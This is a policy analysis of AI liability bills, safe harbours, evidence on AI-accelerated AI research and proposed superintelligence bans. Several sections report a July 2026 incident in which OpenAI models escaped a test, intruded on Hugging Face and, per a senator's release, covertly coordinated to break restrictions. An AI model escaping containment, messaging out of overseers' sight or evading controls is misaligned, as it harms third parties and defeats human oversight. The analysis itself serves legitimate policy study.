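Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Character.AI settled *Garcia*, so no appeals court will resolve this question in that case. Stan also reports that courts have refused to extend to chatbots the protection of Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Losing that protection exposes developers to lawsuits but does not make their chatbots products under liability law.

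In California, where the coordinated ChatGPT cases are pending, earlier decisions about social media differ on product liability. In 2023, a state judge in Los Angeles rejected strict product liability claims against social media companies but let a negligence claim proceed. A month later, a federal judge in the state examined each feature separately and allowed some product claims. More rulings on chatbots are likely. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI in one week of October 2026.

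### The July 2026 incident

The Product Liability Directive would not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI's models escaped before the new rules applied, and the directive does not compensate companies. Hugging Face's losses were also mainly copied data and staff time. The recitals distinguish a data leak from the destruction of data, and the directive also excludes data used for work.

Suppose instead that a similar escape in 2027 wiped a private individual's family photographs. She could claim the cost of recovering them. The developer would argue that it had never placed the model on the market, but that defence might fail because the directive also covers products "put into service". A product is put into service when it is first used commercially in the EU, if nobody has yet supplied it to others, and a company that develops a product for its own use can count as its manufacturer. A developer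 that tested an unreleased model in Paris might therefore be liable, though it would have a much better defence if it had run the test in San Francisco.

The AI Liability Directive would have suited Hugging Face better if European law had governed the case, because it covered claims by companies and OpenAI's missed warnings are evidence of fault. But its main benefit, the presumption of causation, would have helped little, because OpenAI has already admitted what its models did. National law would have determined whether Hugging Face could recover a mainly financial loss.

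The AI LEAD Act would apply retroactively, so it could cover the July incident if Congress passed it. But Barnes & Thornburg's summary lists individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General as those who could sue, so Hugging Face, a company, might have to rely on a government to bring the case. The strict liability claim also requires a sale, so, like existing product liability law, it is a poor fit for OpenAI's in-house test.

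On September 30, 2026, senators from both parties said the makers and users of advanced AI models should face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies a stronger reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents.

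## The opposite proposal: legal protection for developers who meet safety standards

Some legislators and scholars want to reduce developers' exposure to lawsuits. Most of them propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from lawsuits if it meets stated conditions, such as publishing safety information or passing an independent audit. Others want federal law to override state law (pre-emption) so that companies would not face different rules in every state.

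### The case against special liability for AI

Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes a separate body of liability law for AI. Lyons (2025) argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that an applicant who loses a job because of his race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. In his view, general law on discrimination, fraud and negligence covers all three, and any gap is a fault in the general law. He approves of a Utah law that stops companies from escaping consumer protection rules by blaming their AI.

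In his view, special rules discourage companies from using AI even where it would be fairer than people, and favour the largest firms, which can afford audits, lawyers and insurance that start-ups and nonprofits cannot. His main examples, a Colorado law on decisions such as hiring and lending and a New York City rule on bias audits, concern businesses that use AI. His argument about size applies much less to the ARCH Act, which covers only companies with enormous training runs.

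Lyons's argument also counts against safe harbours. If courts should treat harm from AI like any other harm, AI developers should not get an immunity that car makers lack. And if certification is expensive, a start-up that cannot afford it will stay fully liable while its larger rivals are protected.

The case for special protection comes from Dean Ball, who in 2025 was a fellow at Fathom, which promotes private certification of AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He also imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and asks whether the seller of the water should be liable for everything anyone later does with a human mind.

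The comparison works better for some kinds of misuse than for others. A phone company carries whatever its customers say, whereas a model generates its own answers and its developer can train it to refuse some requests. Governments also regulate many of these older industries heavily, as Ball acknowledges.

His practical objections are stronger. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggling to find affordable insurance. By most estimates, only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% in the federal vaccine compensation programme. Juries without technical expertise could end up setting the first real standards for frontier AI, and a single bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China. The vaccine programme is an awkward precedent for a safe harbour, though,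 because it gives injured people another source of money, which the safe harbours that legislators have proposed for AI do not.

### The RISE Act

U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect developers when "learned professionals", such as doctors, lawyers and engineers, use AI in their work for clients. A patient who asks a chatbot for advice directly could still sue its developer.

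To qualify, a developer would have to publish three things before deployment:

- a model card, which describes the training data, test results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards
- the model specification, which includes the hidden instructions the model receives, any "constitution" used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate its answers
- clear documentation for professionals on the product's known failures and proper uses

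The developer could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product could fail. If it missed the deadline, it would lose protection for harm caused by the delay. Recklessness or wilful misconduct would also void the protection, and claims of fraud or knowing misrepresentation could still go ahead.

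*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Sen. Cynthia Lummis's office, denies that this is "blanket immunity", since professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give. But professionals are generally liable only if they are careless. Suppose a developer carelessly leaves a whole type of scan out of the training data for a hospital's AI, and the AI then misses a tumour that a reasonable radiologist would also have missed. The radiologist did nothing wrong and the developer is immune, so the patient gets no compensation. As AI becomes better than doctors at such work, relying on it will more often be reasonable, and more patients will be in this position.

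The immunity also covers claims by people other than clients. If an engineer uses AI to design a footbridge and an error makes it collapse, an injured passer-by could not sue the developer.

The bill oddly counts a false or misleading output as an "error" only if a reasonable developer could have foreseen that it would cause harm. Read literally, the bill protects developers from claims over foreseeable harm but not unforeseeable harm, unless the developer had presented the product as able to do the task. This would rarely matter under negligence law, where unforeseeable harm seldom leads to liability, but it could matter in a state that adopted strict liability.

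The disclosure requirements are the bill's best feature. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that advised Lummis's office, tentatively endorsed the bill, according to VentureBeat (2025). He worried that a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret, that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and that firms might redact too much. The first concern is the most serious, because companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to opt out.

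The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Private certifiers

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part and which body to use. Those that passed the audit would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

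Ball argues that several competing certifiers could adapt to new technology faster than one agency, but developers might choose the most lenient one. As a safeguard, he proposes that if the commission finds a certifier negligent and revokes its licence, every developer it has certified loses protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the commission might hesitate to use this power, because doing so would punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

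California's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, began as a broader version of this plan. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), a certificate would have given developers, deployers and users a complete defence to claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The committee gives the example of a taxi company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the taxi company or the developer. Even if the state later withdrew the certifier's authority, the defence would still have applied, because it depended on whether the software was certified when the injury happened.

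The committee also noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself. Consumer lawyers opposed the bill, but so did the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which represent the kinds of company it would have protected. The two business groups complained that the standards were vague and that the certifiers excluded industry.

In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which victims could overcome with contrary evidence. The presumption gives developers little, since a victim suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness.

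### Harm that the standard did not foresee

Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI object to safe harbours because nobody yet knows how large the risks are or which precautions work. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, submitted to a California working group, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) add that a developer can already cite its good practices in court as evidence of reasonable care. Immunity would remove the developer's incentive to do anything the standard doesn't require.

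Suppose a certifier's standard covers only help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it tests a model for those dangers. The developer could also spend $2 million testing whether the model gives dangerous instructions to chemical plant operators and fixing what it finds, which would prevent $20 million of expected harm. Skipping that test would be negligent under Learned Hand's formula. With a complete safe harbour, the developer saves $2 million by skipping it, and other people bear the $20 million. An exception for recklessness helps mainly when the developer knew of the danger, and a developer that never ran the test can say it didn't know.

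Supporters of safe harbours reasonably reply that if experts cannot say which precautions work, a jury cannot either. The jury will also judge with hindsight, so a developer that did everything a competent inspector asked could still lose. But the jury knows what went wrong, while the certifier has to guess in advance. The certifier's judgement is therefore more useful for dangers it tested for than for those it missed.

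That suggests a narrower safe harbour, in which a certificate for biological risks would protect a developer only against claims about those risks. In the example, the developer would stay liable for the chemical plant. Ball himself suggests other compromises, such as full protection only for incidents that cause less than $500 million in damage, with a presumption of reasonable care above that.

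Weil and colleagues also accept that limiting liability may make sense in fields such as healthcare, where many patients come to harm even when everyone is careful and lawsuits over blameless conduct are common. This concession helps Lummis, because such fields are part of what the RISE Act covers. They think the case for liability is strongest for extreme risks and for harm to outsiders, who never had a chance to bargain with the developer.

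### Illinois protects catastrophes, then changes course

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, had nearly the same thresholds as the ARCH Act but would have protected frontier developers from liability for harm on that scale. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a human.

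The developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on its tests. It would have lost protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could have redacted trade secrets and other proprietary information without giving reasons, and no outside auditor would have checked its work.

The bill would have shielded developers from negligence suits over catastrophes but not over smaller accidents, weakening the incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. Under its thresholds, if a terrorist used a model to make a weapon that killed 99 people and seriously injured nobody else, the families could sue the developer for negligence, but they could not if it killed 100. The bill also offered nothing to developers of smaller models, despite Lyons's concern for start-ups.

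OpenAI defended the bill, saying it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that the law on highly dangerous activities doesn't usually require proof of intent or recklessness. Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026) quotes an advocacy group, the Secure AI Project, whose poll found that 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question, as the group describes it, did not mention the safety conditions, and this omission may have raised the figure.

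The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee in May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which makes Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission*, 2026).

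California also separated safety assessments from legal immunity. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes it as a framework for independent safety assessments. The legislature's digest of the final version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), contains no protection from lawsuits. This time safety groups supported the bill, while technology trade associations still opposed it.

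| Proposal | Claims affected | Can victims recover if the developer was careless but not reckless? | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Errors in professionals' work | No | In committee |
| Ball's plan | Misuse by others | Only if the carelessness was gross | Not enacted |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Injury and property damage | No | Amended in April 2025 |
| SB 813, April 2025 | Injury and property damage | Yes, if they rebut the presumption of care | Presumption later dropped |
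| SB 3444 | Certain catastrophes | No | Stalled since May 2026 |

Fathom has taken the idea to other states, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) said it would. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot scheme, Fathom reports, and the Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* ordered a study. An Ohio draft still includes a presumption in court for developers that complete the process, according to Citizen Portal. A state that makes audits compulsory, as Illinois has, no longer needs to offer companies immunity in return for accepting them.

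### Federal pre-emption

The usual argument for pre-emption is that companies cannot follow fifty conflicting sets of rules. The conflict between safety laws has been modest so far. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois follows California's template and uses the same thresholds. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that California, New York and Illinois have created "essentially a national framework".

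The strict liability bills differ far more. For example, New York's protects only people who weren't using the model, while New Jersey's protects users. A developer that sells one model nationwide would have to plan for the strictest law. But states have long had their own negligence and product liability laws, and carmakers still sell the same car in every state.

Attempts to override state AI laws have repeatedly met political or legal obstacles. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Lyons reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, renewed his call for a moratorium that September. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

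Anthropic, which had opposed the Illinois shield, drafted a federal bill that would override some state laws. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026. After safety advocates criticised it, Anthropic said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

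A federal law meant to block state regulations can also block ordinary lawsuits. One federal statute bars states from adding their own "requirements" for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this word includes duties under tort law, so a patient whose catheter had burst could not sue over a device that federal regulators had approved. Regulators spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each device of this kind. An AI law with similar wording could give developers the same immunity in return for much lighter checks. If Congress wanted to block special AI statutes but keep negligence claims, the option closest to Lyons's position, it would have to say so clearly.

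### The July 2026 incident

None of these safe harbours would clearly have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face. The RISE Act would not have applied because no licensed professional was serving a client. The damage was far below the Illinois thresholds. Under the original SB 813, OpenAI would have needed a certificate for the models involved, one of which was an unreleased prototype.

Ball excludes such cases from his plan. More than a year before the incident, he wrote that if an OpenAI model escaped from a secure test and began defrauding people, the company "could and likely should" face tort liability. The immunity he proposes covers misuse by others, and in July nobody outside OpenAI was using the models.

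Certification might still have changed OpenAI's precautions before the intrusion. SB 813 originally required certifiers to plan for models that act autonomously or escape, so an auditor could have examined how OpenAI isolated its tests. But the clearest warnings came only weeks before the intrusion, so a yearly audit could easily have missed them.

If the models' escape had caused $2 billion of damage, it would have exposed the flaw in the Illinois bill, because OpenAI could have claimed protection by arguing that its staff were careless but not reckless when they let the test continue. That claim would have been weakest for the prototype, since the bill requires a report when a model is released and OpenAI never released the prototype.

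## How much AI code AI writes, and whether it speeds up research

Liability rules leave developers free to build models however they like, provided they pay for certain kinds of damage. The remaining proposals would limit how developers do their research, especially how much of it they delegate to AI. The effect of such a limit depends on how much of the work AI already does and whether this has sped up research. The leading companies agree that AI now writes most of their code but disagree about whether it has made research much faster.

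### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the most detailed account. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, or accepted into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

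Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In March 2026 the company asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with a model called Mythos Preview, compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much.

Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and people are bad at judging this. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran a trial in early 2025 in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. It had made them about 20% slower, according to Kwa (2026), a researcher there. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is a reason to distrust self-reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic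 had framed the questions.

Anthropic's staff still choose which problems to work on, decide which results to trust and recognise dead ends. They also review code, which has become a bottleneck because Claude writes it faster than they can check it.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one test, Anthropic gives a model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold one. The AI safety project described earlier also had a fixed goal, with scoring rules written by people. The models closed 97% of the gap between a weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while the human researchers closed 23%. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

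The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step. A second model, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

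OpenAI's results are similarly uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). The research group Epoch AI has built a test of whether AI can automate AI research, and the early answer is no, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026).

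### Google's steady trend

Google DeepMind uses AI in much the same way, but Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

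Google's 88% and Anthropic's 80% could both be true of the same company, because a person can steer work in which AI writes the code. For example, an engineer might describe a change, have Claude write all the code, and correct its approach halfway through.

In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (RSI) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is far short of full RSI. His remark is hard to reconcile with the October report, though not impossible. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a lab might need a lot of help from AI just to keep progress steady. He may also have been thinking of more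 recent work. But companies have a reason to sound cautious in a safety report and impressive in an interview, and outsiders can't check the underlying data from either statement.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much better access. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

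The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| How METR calculated it | Rate compared with the earlier period |
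|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Unreleased models are important evidence for this speedup. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

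METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the rate would be about 1.2 without it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks other factors unrelated to AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

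Epoch AI has a different explanation for faster progress across the industry. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models explain METR's result less well, because its earlier period already included the first of them.

METR lists several reasons its estimate could be too high. Progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, or factors other than AI may have mattered more than METR thinks. Models are also approaching the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. It is also unclear whether better scores on well-specified tasks mean equal gains on messier work.

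*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding outsiders are least able to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR may be right, but eleven weeks is a short time to find a limit that a company has not yet reached. Shortages of computing power or human judgement might appear only after AI has taken over more of the work.

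### Why more code need not mean faster research

Suppose an experiment takes 20 days. A researcher spends five days writing the code, the chips take ten to run it, and the researcher needs another five to interpret the results and choose what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the experiment takes 15.5 days, and research goes about 1.3 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, the experiment would take 15 days. This is an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole process can get.

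That example is too rigid in one way, because a researcher with cheap code can also run more experiments at once or test each idea more thoroughly. Kwa's model allows for this. It assumes that Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps them with nothing else. Under a standard economic formula, each researcher's output then grows with the square root of the amount of code:

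8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa therefore uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If computing power stays the same and eight times as much code makes labour 2.8 times as productive, progress is 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast.

The true gain could be smaller. AI may use more lines than a person to do the same job, and Kwa's rough central estimate, from METR's trial, is 1.8 times as many lines. In that case, Anthropic's eightfold increase would be about 4.4-fold, and progress under the same formulas would be only 1.5 times as fast. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's systems. The engineer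 in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make these fixes, but they did not advance Anthropic's research by four years.

The gain could be larger, since AI presumably helps with more than coding. Kwa also thinks the eightfold increase is evidence against a hard limit. If the other half of a researcher's job were a complete bottleneck, there would be no point in writing more than twice as much code. This assumes researchers spend their time sensibly, and Kwa accepts that they may write some code because it is fun. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

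Greenblatt's formula also casts doubt on METR's 80%. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to give them more chips. Doubling labour alone would make progress 1.46 times as fast, doubling research compute alone would make it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both would make it twice as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the extra chips are counted. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because Tadepalli is referring to the compute researchers use to test ideas. His result does depend on how many extra chips Anthropic's researchers received.

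Restricting the use of AI in AI research would remove most of the acceleration if AI's labour explains most of it. But if extra chips explain half, a company could keep much of its speed by buying more of them. Tadepalli therefore favours limits on research compute.

### Which measurements could serve as a legal test?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the company's measurements into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include how much employees use AI agents, what the agents cost compared with employees' pay, and how researchers divide their time. The process measures cover research activity and researchers' opinions of AI. The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments run and scores on a capability index. A regulator could also ask what share of research spending goes to computing power instead of salaries, what AI agents may do without permission, and how often they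 bypass human oversight.

Any of these could help a government understand what is happening, and companies could give the sensitive figures only to auditors or officials. A legal limit is more demanding, because a company must know in advance whether it is complying and will have a strong incentive to make its figures look good.

| Measurement | What it shows | Weakness as a legal test |
|---|---|---|
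| AI's share of code | How much of the writing AI has taken over | Treats a trivial fix like a major discovery |
| Cost of AI agents compared with staff pay | How heavily the company relies on agents | Falls when agents get cheaper, even if they do more |
| Staff estimates of productivity | Whether people feel faster | Unreliable and easy to influence |
| Growth on a capability index | Whether progress has sped up | Known only afterwards, and sensitive to method |
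| Cases of AI getting round oversight | Whether people are losing control | Punishes companies that look hardest |
| Research compute | The size of the research effort | Does not show whether people or AI direct it |
| What AI may do without approval | Whether people still make the decisions | Approval can become a formality |

Anthropic's own warning threshold shows how awkward a limit on acceleration would be. The threshold is reached when AI doubles the company's pace of progress. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in a fuller, private version the company gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.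 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

If the law set a limit of 2, the company and the regulator could spend months arguing over the difference between 1.97 and 2, even though the uncertainty in the data is far larger than that. Such a measurement could reasonably trigger an inspection, but it is too uncertain to justify a fine.

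Research compute and permissions are better candidates. A law could require a person to approve every experiment that uses more than 1,000 chips for a day, and an inspector could compare the approvals with the data centre's records of what ran. Matching records would not prove that anyone had thought about the decisions, since an employee who approves 200 experiments a day can give little thought to each. But the inspector could also check how long the employee spent on each experiment and how many they turned down.

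### A literal ban on AI-written code

The simplest restriction, a ban on using AI to write code for an AI system, would stop a lot of ordinary software maintenance. In one unattended eleven-hour run, Google's Gemini 4 Argon looked for improvements to a toolkit that programmers use to build AI agents. Google accepted two of them, one of which cut the toolkit's loading time by 21%, according to InfoQ's *Google Optimizes Agent Development Kit's 200K-line Python Codebase Overnight* (2026). This made the toolkit more convenient but didn't make the next Gemini model more intelligent. A literal ban would still cover this work, along with Claude's 800 fixes, a security patch for a chatbot, and a hospital's use of a coding assistant to improve software that reads scans.

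The ban would be drastic for a frontier developer. If Anthropic's engineers went back to their 2024 pace, they would merge an eighth as much code as they do now, but on Kwa's figures, research would still run at a little over half its current speed. The company would also lose AI help with safety research and fixing faults in models that the public already uses.

The ban would also be difficult to enforce. Even Anthropic, which has good reason to keep records, cannot trace the origin of all its code. An engineer could ask a model for a solution and retype it. AI systems also depend on open-source software written by people worldwide, many of whom use AI. By mid-2026 programmers and their AI agents were submitting 275 million changes a week to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and no regulator could establish who or what had written each one.

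Worse, the ban would miss much of what worries its supporters. A model could choose every experiment, interpret the results and specify exactly what human programmers should build, and the company would still comply with the ban as long as people typed the code. This would be much closer to full RSI than an engineer's use of autocomplete. Most current proposals therefore target something narrower, such as research that AI carries out without people in charge, the use of a new model to build its successor, or the total computing power a company uses for research.

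### The July 2026 incident

A literal ban would not have prohibited the test from which OpenAI's models escaped. Neither the test nor the break-in at Hugging Face involved writing code for a new AI system. At most, the ban might have delayed the incident by slowing the models' development.

It could also have slowed the repairs. OpenAI needed software to better isolate its tests and monitor its models. If that software counted as part of an AI system, the company's engineers would have had to write all of it by hand.

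## Bills in the US Congress to ban AI that automates AI research

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw any AI system able to automate AI research, even if nobody uses it for that. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on September 23, 2026. Representative Ro Khanna has announced a separate bill against models that improve themselves, and in November Casar called for a much shorter bill covering only such models.

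### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act forbids

The Act would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It defines this as a system that either outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

A second ban is the one that reaches AI research. It covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, which quotes the text of the bill (S. 5493), nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one of the six characteristics on the list. Deployment includes use inside the developer's own company. The list includes the capacity to:

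- "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- get round restrictions to hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Reason gives the first two, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives the other three. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors had promised to ban when they announced the bill on September 3.

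The Act would also pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the ARCH Act's, and the ten thousand chips in the earlier example would reach it in under 12 days. By outside estimates, GPT-4 passed it in 2023. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

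Tying the end of the pause to staffing is risky. A president who disliked the department could leave posts empty, and the pause would continue even if the rules were ready.

Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsors Sanders and Casar liken this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They say companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution.

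Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law, because the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. In American criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. Suppose early tests suggest that a new model can plan and run AI experiments by itself. A manager who cancels the remaining tests and gives the model to her research staff could be guilty, even though she never confirmed that it could. If she had no idea that the model might have these abilities, she would be careless at most, which is not enough for a conviction.

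### Why the sponsors want it

Sanders and Casar argue that AI companies have admitted they are losing control of their models and are building stronger ones anyway. Much of their evidence comes from the July incident. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. One message read, "We should obey collective". According to the press release, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

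The sponsors also want to hold companies to their own promises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each said they would stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. This is a good argument for legislation of some kind, because each company now decides for itself whether it has reached that point, and a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors.

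But the July incident is mainly evidence of poor containment, and it doesn't show that AI research becomes dangerous when AI does it. The case for that claim depends on the fear of an intelligence explosion and on evidence such as METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Associated Press report *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (Fortune, 2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most probably end in an existential catastrophe. Their statements carry some weight because both men work for companies the bill would restrict. However, they support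 a ban on superintelligence without discussing whether the list of precursor characteristics is a sensible way to prevent it.

### Khanna's bill and the short bill

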